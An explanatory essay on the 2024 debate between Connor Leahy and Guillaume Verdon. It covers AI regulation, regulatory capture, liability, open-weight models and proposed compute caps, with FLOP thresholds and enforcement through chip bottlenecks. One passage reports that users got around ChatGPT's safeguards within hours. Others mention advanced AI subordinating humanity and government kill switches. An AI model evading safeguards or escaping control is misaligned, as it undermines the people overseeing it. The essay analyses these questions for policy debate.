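# Regulation, open source and decentralization in the Leahy–Verdon debate on AI

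## The debate and the policy question behind it

On 3 February 2024 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) released a three-hour debate between Connor Leahy and Guillaume Verdon about how fast people should develop artificial intelligence, and who should be able to slow them down. At the time, Leahy ran Conjecture, a London company that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. Verdon, a physicist with his own chip company, had built a following on Twitter (now X) as "Beff Jezos". He had co-founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, and was its best-known voice. The movement holds that people should speed up technological growth, including AI, rather than restrain it. MLST titled the episode *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). "Doomer", its label for Leahy, is the usual mocking word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe. The moderator stayed almost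 entirely out of the argument.

Much of the conversation was about physics and moral philosophy, but its practical side was a dispute over what governments should do about AI. That dispute involves a few specialized terms.

### The terms of the dispute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model when Leahy and Verdon debated, but much cheaper models have since surpassed it.

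Developers make such a model by running huge amounts of text through a neural network and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. For language models a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators like the figure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because very large runs need thousands of specialised chips in buildings that are hard to hide. It measures what goes into a model, though, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A compute threshold is an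 amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, such as the duty to report in the US executive order of October 2023. A compute cap is an amount that no developer may exceed, or may exceed only with a licence.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. People loosely call these models open source, although developers often keep the training data private. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a customer or switch the model off, but a developer that releases the weights cannot recall the copies or stop people from retraining the model to remove its safeguards.

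Regulatory capture occurs when firms shape the rules or regulators that govern them to their own advantage, with or without bribery. If a licence costs every applicant ten million dollars, a company with billions in revenue can easily pay it, but a start-up may never open. An established firm can therefore benefit overall from a rule that costs it money.

### The two speakers

Verdon described his career in December 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. He began in theoretical physics, studying black holes and cosmology, then moved into quantum machine learning, which tries to run learning algorithms on quantum computers. He took his doctorate in that field and worked on quantum computing at Google and at X, the secretive research arm of Google's parent company, Alphabet. After about eight years, he decided that he had been studying the very large and the very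 small, while life happens at scales in between, where thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, matters most. He quit, moved back in with his parents, sold his car and bought about $100,000 of graphics processors. The company that followed, Extropic, designs chips that use the natural randomness of electronic circuits for generative AI.

E/acc grew out of the same physics. Verdon and his e/acc co-founder, who still goes only by "bayeslord", wrote its manifesto at about the time Verdon founded the company. Verdon told Fridman that its central idea is that arrangements of matter which capture more free energy and give off more heat are exponentially more likely to arise, so the universe tends towards life and growth. He applied this idea to institutions, arguing that variety among companies, cultures, governments and ideas keeps a society adaptable because competition shifts resources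 to whatever grows, and that suppressing variety takes away that ability.

He was also reacting to pessimism about technology, which he saw spreading online around the turn of 2022 and thought was self-fulfilling. In a March 2023 conversation recorded in diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), "Beff" said he started the movement partly because of the harm done by the "EA or doomer mind virus". EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by careful calculation. Many of its members worry about AI, and the name e/acc is a play on the movement's name.

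Forbes identified Verdon as the person behind the account in December 2023, mainly by matching recordings of his voice. The account had just reached 50,000 followers. Verdon objected on political as well as personal grounds. He told Fridman that AI executives had cared what his anonymous community thought of their moves, and that they now knew where to apply pressure.

Leahy began in open-source AI as a co-founder of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built large language models and gave them away. In March 2022 he, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture as a for-profit company for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Its investors included Patrick and John Collison and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Before the debate Leahy had signed two well-known public appeals. The first, in March 2023, called on laboratories to pause training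 systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The second, in May, placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November he took part in the first international AI Safety Summit, in Britain.

In February 2024 Leahy still worked at Conjecture, though he already had ties to the campaign group ControlAI. He had worked with the group in the autumn of 2023 to press for a pause on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, and he later served as an adviser. He moved to ControlAI only in 2026, after announcing that March that Conjecture was closing, and ControlAI's *Connor Leahy* gives his present title as US Executive Director. ControlAI's *About Us* describes a non-profit that drafts bills, lobbies politicians and runs publicity campaigns. It is a company limited by guarantee in Britain and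 a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a tax status that lets a group lobby far more freely than a charity may. Andrea Miotti founded it and is its chief executive. According to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*, the group now wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. That goes well beyond a six-month pause, and Leahy's arguments in 2024 should not be assumed to include the whole of this later programme.

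Both men had a financial interest in the debate. Leahy's company, Conjecture, needed alignment to be a problem worth paying to solve, and Verdon's, Extropic, needs demand for AI hardware to keep growing. Extropic has since moved closer to the state. Extropic (2026) announced in July that it had signed a $75 million letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce to scale up its technology and bring it onshore. In early September Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) reported a more than hundredfold gain in energy efficiency over graphics processors for a family of AI models that the company designed around its Z1 chip. A founder can accept industrial support and oppose regulation without contradicting himself, but the support makes it harder to see him as an outsider.

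### How the argument ran

The recording exists as a podcast and a YouTube video. Comparing the podcast with MLST's chapter times for the video shows that each passage comes about five minutes later on YouTube.

| Podcast (h:min) | YouTube (h:min) | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:05 | 0:10 | Whether any technology should be banned; leaded gasoline | 24 min |
| 0:29 | 0:34 | False vacuum collapse; dangerous aliens; risk tolerance | 10 min |
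| 0:39 | 0:45 | Growth versus value; "is" versus "ought" | 23 min |
| 1:02 | 1:08 | AI; war and global competition | 9 min |
| 1:11 | 1:16 | Open-source F-16 designs; offence versus defence | 18 min |
| 1:29 | 1:34 | Morality and value | 15 min |
| 1:44 | 1:49 | What Leahy would do | 7 min |
| 1:51 | 1:56 | Institutions and regulation | 36 min |
| 2:27 | 2:32 | Competition versus regulation | 6 min |
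| 2:33 | 2:38 | Existential risks and planning for the future | 9 min |

The debate turned to AI only after an hour. The earlier examples are still relevant because they test how widely a general argument against restraint applies. For decades, refiners added a lead compound to gasoline to stop engines from knocking. The additive worked and sold, but it also spread a poison that harms children's brains. Drivers benefited at once while other people were harmed years later, so there was little market pressure to correct the mistake, and governments eventually banned the additive from road fuel. An accelerationist can accept all of this and still hold that the law should wait until a harm is evident.

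That reply does not work for a machine that could trigger false vacuum collapse. Some physicists think that empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If they are right, a violent enough event could set off a collapse that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Verdon's argument for variety depends on trial and error, but nobody would survive the first error with such a machine to learn from it. Anyone who would ban the machine in advance accepts that prior restraint is sometimes right. The remaining question is whether advanced AI is at all like such a machine.

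The exchange on "is" and "ought" concerned a different weak point. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that statements about how things are do not, on their own, imply how they should be. Even if thermodynamics favours systems that grow, it does not follow that growth is good, or that a parliament does wrong when it restrains some kind of growth. Verdon seems to have recognised the strength of this objection, because at one point in the debate he allowed that he valued things other than growth and free energy for their own sake.

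Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who took timestamped notes on the whole debate, observed that Verdon's positions were examined far more than Leahy's in the first two hours. He thought this reasonable, since most people already knew roughly where Leahy stood, and Leahy did set out his views later. But the recording is more useful for learning how Verdon's premises hold up under questioning than for learning which law Leahy would pass, how he would enforce it and what he would give up for it. If Leahy left a proposal out of the debate, that is weak evidence that he rejected it, and his letters, testimony and interviews from other occasions deserve more weight.

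Mowshowitz's main complaint was that Verdon, though at times he argued carefully and admitted trade-offs, at others slid from modest claims to much stronger ones and back, sometimes within minutes, while insisting that he was asking only for the modest claim. The abusive persona of Verdon's Twitter account did not appear in the debate. Each debater accused the other's side of this kind of "bait and switch". Mowshowitz is not neutral, since he shares many of Leahy's fears about AI, but Verdon's interview with Fridman gives his charge some independent support. There Verdon made the modest claim that healthy competition keeps a system adaptable, which few economists would dispute and which is compatible with quite a lot of regulation. A few minutes later he told Fridman that "the laws of physics say that the future is going to be better", and that he did not think slowing down was an option,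 a position that leaves almost no room for regulation.

Mowshowitz judged Leahy to be consistent and straightforward, and also extreme compared with most people. When the podcast's hosts released further interviews from the day of the debate, in MLST's *Connor Leahy* (2024), they added a disclaimer that they considered both men's views "quite extreme".

### Common ground and the policy disagreement

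Mowshowitz still thought that he, Leahy and the reasonable Verdon had remarkably similar pictures of how the world works, and noted that Leahy had remarked on the similarity too. Even their wording is sometimes similar. MLST's list of topics from the later interviews includes Leahy's view of life as a process that "rides entropy", which is not far from Verdon's fire in search of fuel. The list also includes the need for dynamic, competent and incorruptible institutions, and a worry that AI will widen the gap between the haves and the have-nots. Mowshowitz argued that a few differences within this shared picture were large enough to reverse the decisions that follow from it. In policy, these differences come down to three questions.

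Leahy and Verdon both distrust the big AI companies, but for opposite reasons. Verdon suspects them of wanting regulation. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that his movement wanted to expose proposals from the incumbents that might be useful for regulatory capture, and that talk of doom was perhaps "instrumental to those ends". Leahy had complained in October 2023, ahead of the summit, that the same companies were trying to escape government oversight. Both suspicions could be right, because a company can welcome rules that burden its rivals and resist rules that bind itself.

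*Should governments limit compute?* In a 2023 debate with the programmer George Hotz, Leahy argued for limits as a precaution until people understand the risks of AI better. He was partly worried that someone could discover an algorithm that improves steeply with more computing power, and that dangerous abilities could then appear faster than a legislature can react. Verdon's case for variety counts against limits, because a limit stops experiments before anyone knows which would have gone well and gives a central authority the job of deciding. The answer depends largely on whether AI will give clear warning before it does serious damage, as leaded gasoline did for people who looked for it.

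*Who may hold the strongest models?* Leahy told Hotz that openly sharing dangerous AI knowledge helps bad actors, and the same issue came up in the debate with Verdon as the question of whether to publish the designs of the F-16 fighter jet. Verdon fears concentration more, and according to MLST's summary he warned of centralized control. The natural remedy for that fear is decentralization, which spreads AI capability and decisions about it over many independent holders. Wide release makes it harder for one company or government to dominate everyone else, but it also gives the same tools to more people who might misuse them. Which effect is larger depends on the offence–defence balance, that is, whether a widely available technology helps attackers or defenders more.

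## Regulatory capture and the fear of an AI cartel

Verdon objects to AI regulation largely because of who would write it. About five weeks before the debate, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that his movement favours "reliability engineering", but he expects markets to deliver it better than heavy-handed rules that incumbents write to suit themselves. He brought the same worry to the debate, where, according to MLST, he stressed the dangers of over-legislation.

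### From safety rules to a cartel

Verdon never set the argument out in order, but its steps are easy to piece together. Legislators know little about frontier AI, so they ask the companies that build it for advice. Those companies propose rules that they can meet cheaply, perhaps because they already do most of what the rules require. Smaller rivals find the cost harder to bear, and some give up. The government then relies on a handful of firms for its technology and expertise, and those firms rely on the government to keep competitors out. Verdon told Fridman that he already saw a "weird sort of correlated interest" between the big players and the state. If the two grew too close, he said, the result could be a "government backed AI cartel" with absolute power over the people.

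Verdon had some grounds for suspicion. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had urged a US Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. Licensing is the classic instrument of capture, since existing licence holders gain when the agency refuses a licence to someone else. Altman may well have been sincere about the dangers, but licensing could lead to capture even if he was.

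Verdon was blunter the day after MLST released the debate, in an audio conversation on X. In the transcript, AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), he describes AI safety theorists as "more or less like think tanks, paid for by the AI incumbents". He also says that safety specialists would like a law requiring every company to have an AI safety department, because they would fill the jobs. The accusation about funding is the weaker of the two. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety work at the time, got its money mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz rather than from the AI laboratories, though Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic. The specialists' interest in the jobs is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but not to dismiss them, and the same applies to Verdon, who sells AI chips.

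Verdon told Fridman that some of the leaders of big tech are good people, but that a centralized structure becomes a target for anyone who wants to take it over. He compared the problem to quantum error correction, a technique from his former field. Because the bits of a quantum computer are fragile, engineers spread each piece of information over many of them so that damage to one does not destroy it. People can be fragile too, and when a few of them control everything, someone can take over by corrupting only those few.

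He was still making this argument two years later. In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview with the physicist Steve Hsu at the Manifest conference in Berkeley, apparently in mid-2026, he applied it to Anthropic. He thought its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a good person who underestimated how dishonest other people can be, and that someone worse could take the company from him. He said over-concentrated power becomes "a magnet for power-seeking parasites". This is the most convincing part of the argument, because it doesn't require a conspiracy. But it has little to do with regulation, since a company that beat all its rivals fairly and was never regulated would attract the same people.

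Verdon's remedy is "separation of AI and state". He used the phrase against people who want the United States to keep its best AI closed for fear of its adversaries. He thinks that America's real advantage is its variety, and that a closed national programme would give it up. A state can regulate AI companies, buy from them or subsidize them, and he did not say exactly which of these the separation would rule out. Extropic's letter of intent with the Commerce Department suggests that he does not object to subsidies.

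His own example from 2026 is the reverse of regulatory capture, because in his account the state overpowered a company. He said on Manifold that the government had used Anthropic's model for warfare against the company's wishes, and that the company could then no longer offer it to its other customers. He blamed this on the concentration of the most advanced capabilities in a single firm. Weakening the regulator might help with capture, but it would not stop a defence ministry from pressuring a supplier.

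### Liability and private auditors

Verdon would rely on liability and the market to discipline AI. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system is, or should be, liable for what it does. A business that builds a product on someone else's model would then pay for the model's failures, so it would avoid unreliable models, and developers would have to compete on reliability. He compared the process to the domestication of wolves, in which people kept the animals that suited them and over time got dogs. On X he added that a dangerous AI would "die" because nobody would pay for the chips to run it.

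Fridman tested this by reading him four recommendations from a recent paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, all of whom were worried about the pace of AI development.

| Proposal | Verdon's answer |
|---|---|
| Give independent auditors access to AI laboratories | Auditing firms would appear anyway, because customers want a third party's evidence that a product is reliable |
| Spend a third of AI research and development funding on safety | The fraction is arbitrary; companies would spend whatever they need to compete |
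| Require safety measures when a company finds dangerous capabilities in its models | No direct answer |
| Make tech companies liable for foreseeable and preventable harms | He had already said that those who deploy AI should be liable |

Verdon seems closer to the paper's proposals than he is. The paper's auditors would go inside a laboratory, while the auditors he had in mind would run benchmarks for prospective buyers. On liability, the paper focused on the tech companies and Verdon on the deployer, which may be a small firm that rents a model and cannot inspect it. He passed over the proposal that addresses the case his system handles worst, in which a laboratory discovers a dangerous capability before it has any customers who could leave or anyone has been harmed and could sue.

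Liability is also a weaker deterrent when the harm is much larger than the company. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, so society would gain from any precaution that removed the risk for less than that. But the firm can lose only the $1 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $1 million a year, and owners who cared only about profit would refuse to spend more. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap between the firm's expected loss and society's without officials dictating how to build a model, but a legislature would still have to require it. Insurance would not solve the problem for a catastrophe that left no functioning courts, because the threat of a lawsuit would then have no deterrent effect.

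Fridman also noted that buyers lack perfect information and that some sellers manipulate or act in bad faith. Verdon replied that this is why society needs freedom of information and of speech. That is a reasonable answer for faults that customers can see and complain about, but it does not help much with a laboratory's internal test results, which outsiders cannot discuss until the laboratory publishes them. Private auditors may not solve this either if the seller pays them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top grades to much debt that later failed.

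Even a perfectly informed buyer may not care whether an AI system harms other people. Verdon described a market that selects for AI systems that are safe and aligned, in the sense that "they do what you want them to do". But a fraudster also wants a model that reliably does what he wants, and his victims suffer the harm. A listener in the X conversation made a similar point about carbon emissions, arguing that because they harm everyone, making the emitter pay is arguably a libertarian policy and does not require an authoritarian state. The same reasoning applies readily to AI.

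Verdon has a good reply to this, which is that governments fail too and are much harder to replace. On Manifold he said that companies with bad cultures die out, while governments face so little selective pressure that they adapt slowly and tend to make the worst policy. A bad rule can outlive the problem it was meant for. But the comparison favours companies only where society can safely let the bad ones fail first.

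### Leahy's reply, and Fridman's

Leahy largely shares the distrust of institutions behind Verdon's capture argument. A commenter on *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quoted him from a machine transcript as saying, "I just don't trust our institutions." He added that better institutions might one day handle very powerful technology safely, but that the present ones could not. Verdon concludes that nobody should give weak institutions more power, while Leahy thinks that weak institutions are themselves a danger once the technology is powerful enough, and that people must repair them first.

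According to the same notes, Leahy argued for policy and better institutions late in the debate, and Verdon agreed that "we should do all that" but thought it far too early. Leahy asked how anyone would know when the right time had come. The note-taker thought Leahy's question was one of the worst arguments in the debate, since nobody can name a date in advance. That seems too harsh, because someone who says "not yet" should give some idea of what would change his mind.

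Verdon later said on Manifold that his views had moved from pure decentralization towards a balance, and that some regulation of AI might be possible. He wanted it to work like the Federal Reserve, which adjusts one interest rate and leaves the rest to companies. But he thought that no current proposal had the right scope, and that it was best to have no regulation until people worked out how the technology really works.

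His position has changed less than he suggests. In the X conversation of February 2024, he had already used the Federal Reserve comparison and accepted some top-down control as long as it was "super light touch". His new condition, that AI be fully understood before it is regulated, is also odd coming from him. According to AlphaGrowth, in that same conversation he mocked people who would shut AI down until they understood it, on the grounds that "you'll never know". That objection applies equally to his own condition for regulation.

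Fridman asked Verdon whether an unregulated market might concentrate power if one company made a large leap and kept its methods secret. Verdon doubted that any company could pull away so suddenly, and he looked to open models to keep the leaders in check. On X he blamed monopolies on politicians, who over-regulate an industry, let the incumbents capture the rules and then fault capitalism for the result. That does happen, but AI hardware also has bottlenecks that AI safety rules did not create. Verdon himself had told Fridman that the hardware depends on Nvidia for chips, on TSMC in Taiwan to manufacture them and on ASML for the necessary machines, and that whoever controlled one of these could capture the whole field.

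### The state laws and the White House Accord

Capture theory predicts that incumbents will support the rules and that the rules will burden their smaller rivals most. Later events can test both predictions.

California's SB 1047 fits the theory of regulatory capture badly, because OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill rather than supporting it as a way to shut out competitors. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and undergo outside audits. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Anthropic was a partial exception among the large AI companies. It asked for amendments, obtained many of them and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. An incumbent therefore helped shape the bill, although the bill would have applied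 to Anthropic too.

The laws that followed are milder. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that New York's law will apply from January 2027 to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires published frameworks, protects whistleblowers and allows 15 days for incident reports. Both laws place their main duties on large developers and spare start-ups most of the cost of compliance.

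The lobbying doesn't fit Verdon's account either, because a good deal of the incumbents' and investors' money was on his side. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but technology trade groups fought it. In New York, a political fund called Leading the Future announced a campaign against Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act. The fund had more than $100 million in pledges, and its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Verdon names Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, among the prominent people who took up e/acc.

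A subtler kind of capture fits the facts better. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before any state required one, so a law that requires them adds little to these companies' work and mainly burdens large rivals that had done less. The penalties are also light. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that the law covers. Industry influence may show in how little a law requires. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Interviews with 17 people cannot measure how often this happens, but Verdon's remedy of having no regulation for now is one of the outcomes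 these experts would count as a success for the industry.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, looks much more like the arrangement that Verdon warned about. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The largest developers and the dominant chip designer now have a joint arrangement with the state, and it includes the safety departments that Verdon had mocked on X. He had praised the same administration's AI policy on Manifold as leaning towards deregulation. The deadline also counts somewhat against his belief that customer demand would create auditing firms, since here the government had to ask companies to hire auditors.

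The six companies do not yet form a cartel. Their commitments are voluntary, they still compete with one another, and nothing in the commitments bars a newcomer from training or selling a model. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If the government later makes them a condition of federal contracts or of permission to release a model, and the six companies led the drafting, Verdon's prediction will look much stronger.

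## Compute limits and government oversight

The White House Accord calls for six companies to check their own work more carefully. Leahy wants governments to go much further and ban some AI systems. The debate chapter that MLST devoted to his proposals lasts only seven minutes, but he explained his reasons at length in interviews from 2023 to 2026, and his colleagues at Conjecture and ControlAI have drafted detailed rules.

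### Why Leahy wants a limit

Leahy's argument starts from how little anyone understands neural networks. He told Spencer Greenberg, on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (June 2023), that people do not write a neural network the way they write other software. They grow it by training, and end up with billions of numbers that nobody knows how to read or repair. He said OpenAI's engineers had tried hard to keep ChatGPT from saying bad things, but Twitter users got around those safeguards in about two hours. He could accept such failures in a chatbot, but not in a system that acts on the internet and makes its own plans.

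Leahy thinks competition keeps developers from waiting, which makes ignorance about AI matter more. On Technology and Security's *AI, AGI, tech governance and tech power with Connor Leahy*, recorded after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that AI changes within months while governments take years or decades to act, so "by default there will just be no oversight" and the least careful company will reach AGI first. He also said that the leading laboratories were losing billions of dollars a year, and that many of their leaders continued because they expected AGI to cure disease and let them live forever. If he was right, the market discipline Verdon relies on is weak for these laboratories, because investors will fund them for years before customers make them profitable.

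In the debate, Leahy argued that a society has to set limits on competition and that the state ultimately enforces those limits by force. Verdon afterwards accused him on Twitter of calling for violence. In *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, Mowshowitz called the remark a tactical mistake but the accusation nonsense, because law and peace in general depend on the state's monopoly on force. A compute limit, too, means little unless officials can shut down a data centre whose owner refuses to comply.

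Verdon doubts the danger itself. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he asks people who fear AI to list the steps leading to disaster and give each a probability, and that he usually finds a step that is very unlikely or breaks the laws of physics. If there are five steps and each has an even chance, the chance of all five happening is only about 3 per cent. Leahy had told Greenberg that he dislikes giving concrete scenarios, because critics find one weak detail and dismiss every scenario of that kind. Leahy has a point, since 3 per cent would be the chance of disaster by that one route, and there may be many others. But if nobody offers any estimate, a legislature cannot tell how much progress is worth giving up for a limit.

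### From two thresholds to a criminal ban

Conjecture, which Leahy was running, published its first detailed scheme in July 2023. *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* advised a new British government body with £100 million to spend on AI safety. It proposed two thresholds for training compute but did not put a number on either. Above the lower "Frontier Threshold", developers would face close monitoring and regular audits. Above the higher "Horizon Threshold", the law would prohibit training by default. Companies would register large runs in advance, and the taskforce would have the legal power to request a halt. Conjecture wanted control over training as well as release because an unreleased model could still be stolen, used internally or deployed in another country.

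In October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) suggested a compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP for everyone except a single international laboratory. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, was then at Conjecture. The laboratory would experiment with models at about the level of GPT-4, try to build safer models of equal ability, and move on to stronger ones only after proving those safe. Member states would share the benefits. The paper does not discuss the hardest part, whether such a ban was politically feasible.

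Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, recommended the same cap and described it as "around the size of ChatGPT". He added a middle tier, in which a company could train a model only after showing a regulator that the model would be safe. He contrasted this with the "responsible scaling" policies that some laboratories had adopted, under which a company carries on until tests reveal a dangerous ability. He argued that under those policies auditors have to prove danger, and a company can abandon its promises if it thinks a competitor is being reckless. He also wanted governments to build a "kill switch" and to hold drills to measure how fast officials could stop a training run or withdraw a model.

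Miotti then helped to write *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which would ban the development, possession and use of military and civilian systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twenty times that figure, so on a literal reading the treaty would have outlawed a product that millions of people were already using. Regulation would begin at 10²¹ FLOP. A model with one billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, reaches that level after training on about 170 billion tokens of text, and developers now routinely use far more. Such a low threshold is hard to reconcile with Miotti's assurance that compute limits would leave most of the AI industry alone.

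None of these documents names Leahy as an author, so the 10²⁴ figure is his colleagues' and not necessarily his. He did co-write *The Compendium* with Gabriel Alfour, Miotti and others, published in October 2024 to explain the race to AGI to non-technical readers. When he and Alfour discussed it on Machine Learning Street Talk's *The Compendium* (2025), they warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could subordinate humanity through its greater intelligence. ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, also published in October 2024, is a plan to prevent extinction by AI for at least 20 years. It proposes licences for developers, independent national regulators, limits on self-improving AI, and a requirement to make the case for a system's safety before deploying it.

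Leahy described his position most fully in 2026, on Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*. He said that governments should make it a crime even to try to build superintelligence, as it is with a nuclear bomb. He also wanted them to regulate its "precursors", above all AI systems that build better AI systems without human input. Under his proposal, the United States and China would check each other's compliance. ControlAI was drafting a bill along these lines, which Leahy said was not yet ready to publish.

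The bill's definition of superintelligence comes from one that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed. Leahy summarized it as covering autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the US government. He admitted that this was broad, and compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in thick fog, where it is sensible to stop or crawl. Such a broad definition is awkward in a criminal law because a developer can count FLOP before training starts, but may not know until afterwards whether a system could threaten a government. Regulating precursors would help, because an inspector can observe whether a company has handed its research over to AI.

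Leahy has also spoken of very different waiting periods. In 2023 he told Greenberg that the best physicists might understand neural networks in ten years if they gave up string theory to study them. On Modern CTO he said that three generations of mathematicians, scientists and philosophers might work out how to control superintelligence. He has not necessarily changed his mind, since controlling superintelligence is harder than understanding neural networks, but a ten-year pause and a three-generation pause are different policies.

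### What a compute cap would cover

By the usual formula, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That is close to the largest version of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected them and what safety tests had found. A model of this size fell below that threshold. It would exceed the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Neither measure limits how much compute a developer may use for training. Miotti's cap would have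 made the same run illegal, because it used about 36 times the permitted compute.

Other supporters of a cap have proposed very different limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, would also set the cap at 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would begin monitoring at 10²² FLOP. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* gives 10²⁷ FLOP as an example of a cap, a thousand times MIRI's limit.

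| Rule or proposal | Training compute | Consequence above it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | 10²¹ FLOP | Regulation and safeguards |
| MIRI | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring |
| Miotti, draft treaty and MIRI | 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibition |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk assessment and incident reports |
| US executive order | 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the government |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP | Prohibition |

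Two months after the executive order was issued, Verdon warned Fridman of a government-backed AI cartel. By his reasoning, even a reporting requirement is suspect, because it brings officials and the largest developers into regular private contact. But a reporting requirement is much less intrusive than a cap, since a company that files its report can keep training. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, when few if any models had reached its threshold.

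### Chips as the point of control

Supporters think governments could enforce a cap because advanced chips depend on Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, the bottlenecks that Verdon had listed for Fridman. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. The United States has already used these bottlenecks to restrict China's chip supply. It also controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025).

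Hausenloy and colleagues proposed that member states order cloud companies to block training runs above the limit. Governments would also keep a directory of advanced chips and deny exports to countries that refused to take part. Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate by compute researcher Lennart Heim that probably about 30 organizations could gather enough chips for a frontier model.

That estimate does not help much with a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, because a strict cap is much harder to police than a loose one. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, so a thousand of them reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. Renting them for that long costs one or two million dollars, which thousands of organizations can afford. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time takes 100,000 chips, and a site of that size is hard to hide.

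Verdon sees the same bottlenecks as points of failure. He told Fridman that the density of today's computing pushes AI towards centralization, and that he was working on hardware that would let compute "be everywhere". Extropic would gain from that and lose from a cap on computing power. Its chips could also make a cap harder to enforce. They do much of their work without floating-point arithmetic, so a legal threshold set in FLOP would need a conversion rule for them. If Extropic's reported energy savings carried over to large models, inspectors would also find it harder to spot a secret data centre by its electricity use.

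### The objections

*Efficiency.* Better algorithms and data let developers achieve the same result with less compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months, or falling nearly threefold a year. If it falls threefold a year, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. The rate may now be higher. The evaluator METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the error of OpenAI's base models in predicting text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. That does not translate directly into a yearly saving in compute, but if the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the same result would take 10²³ FLOP after three years.

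Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the threshold over time, and the draft treaty provides for a review at least once a year. This could work for a few years, but not for the 20 proposed in *A Narrow Path*. Threefold annual progress would reduce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 3 × 10¹⁴ over that period, which a phone can perform in minutes. Progress would probably slow if nobody could run large experiments, and MIRI would restrict dangerous AI research as well as training. But restricting research would give the state far more power than Miotti's original cap required.

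Even a fixed cap on compute would slow AI progress. Liz Kendall noted in *24 Months*, an essay she wrote in 2026 as Britain's technology secretary, that the compute behind frontier models had grown fourfold to fivefold a year for more than a decade. A cap would stop that growth, but AI would still advance through better algorithms.

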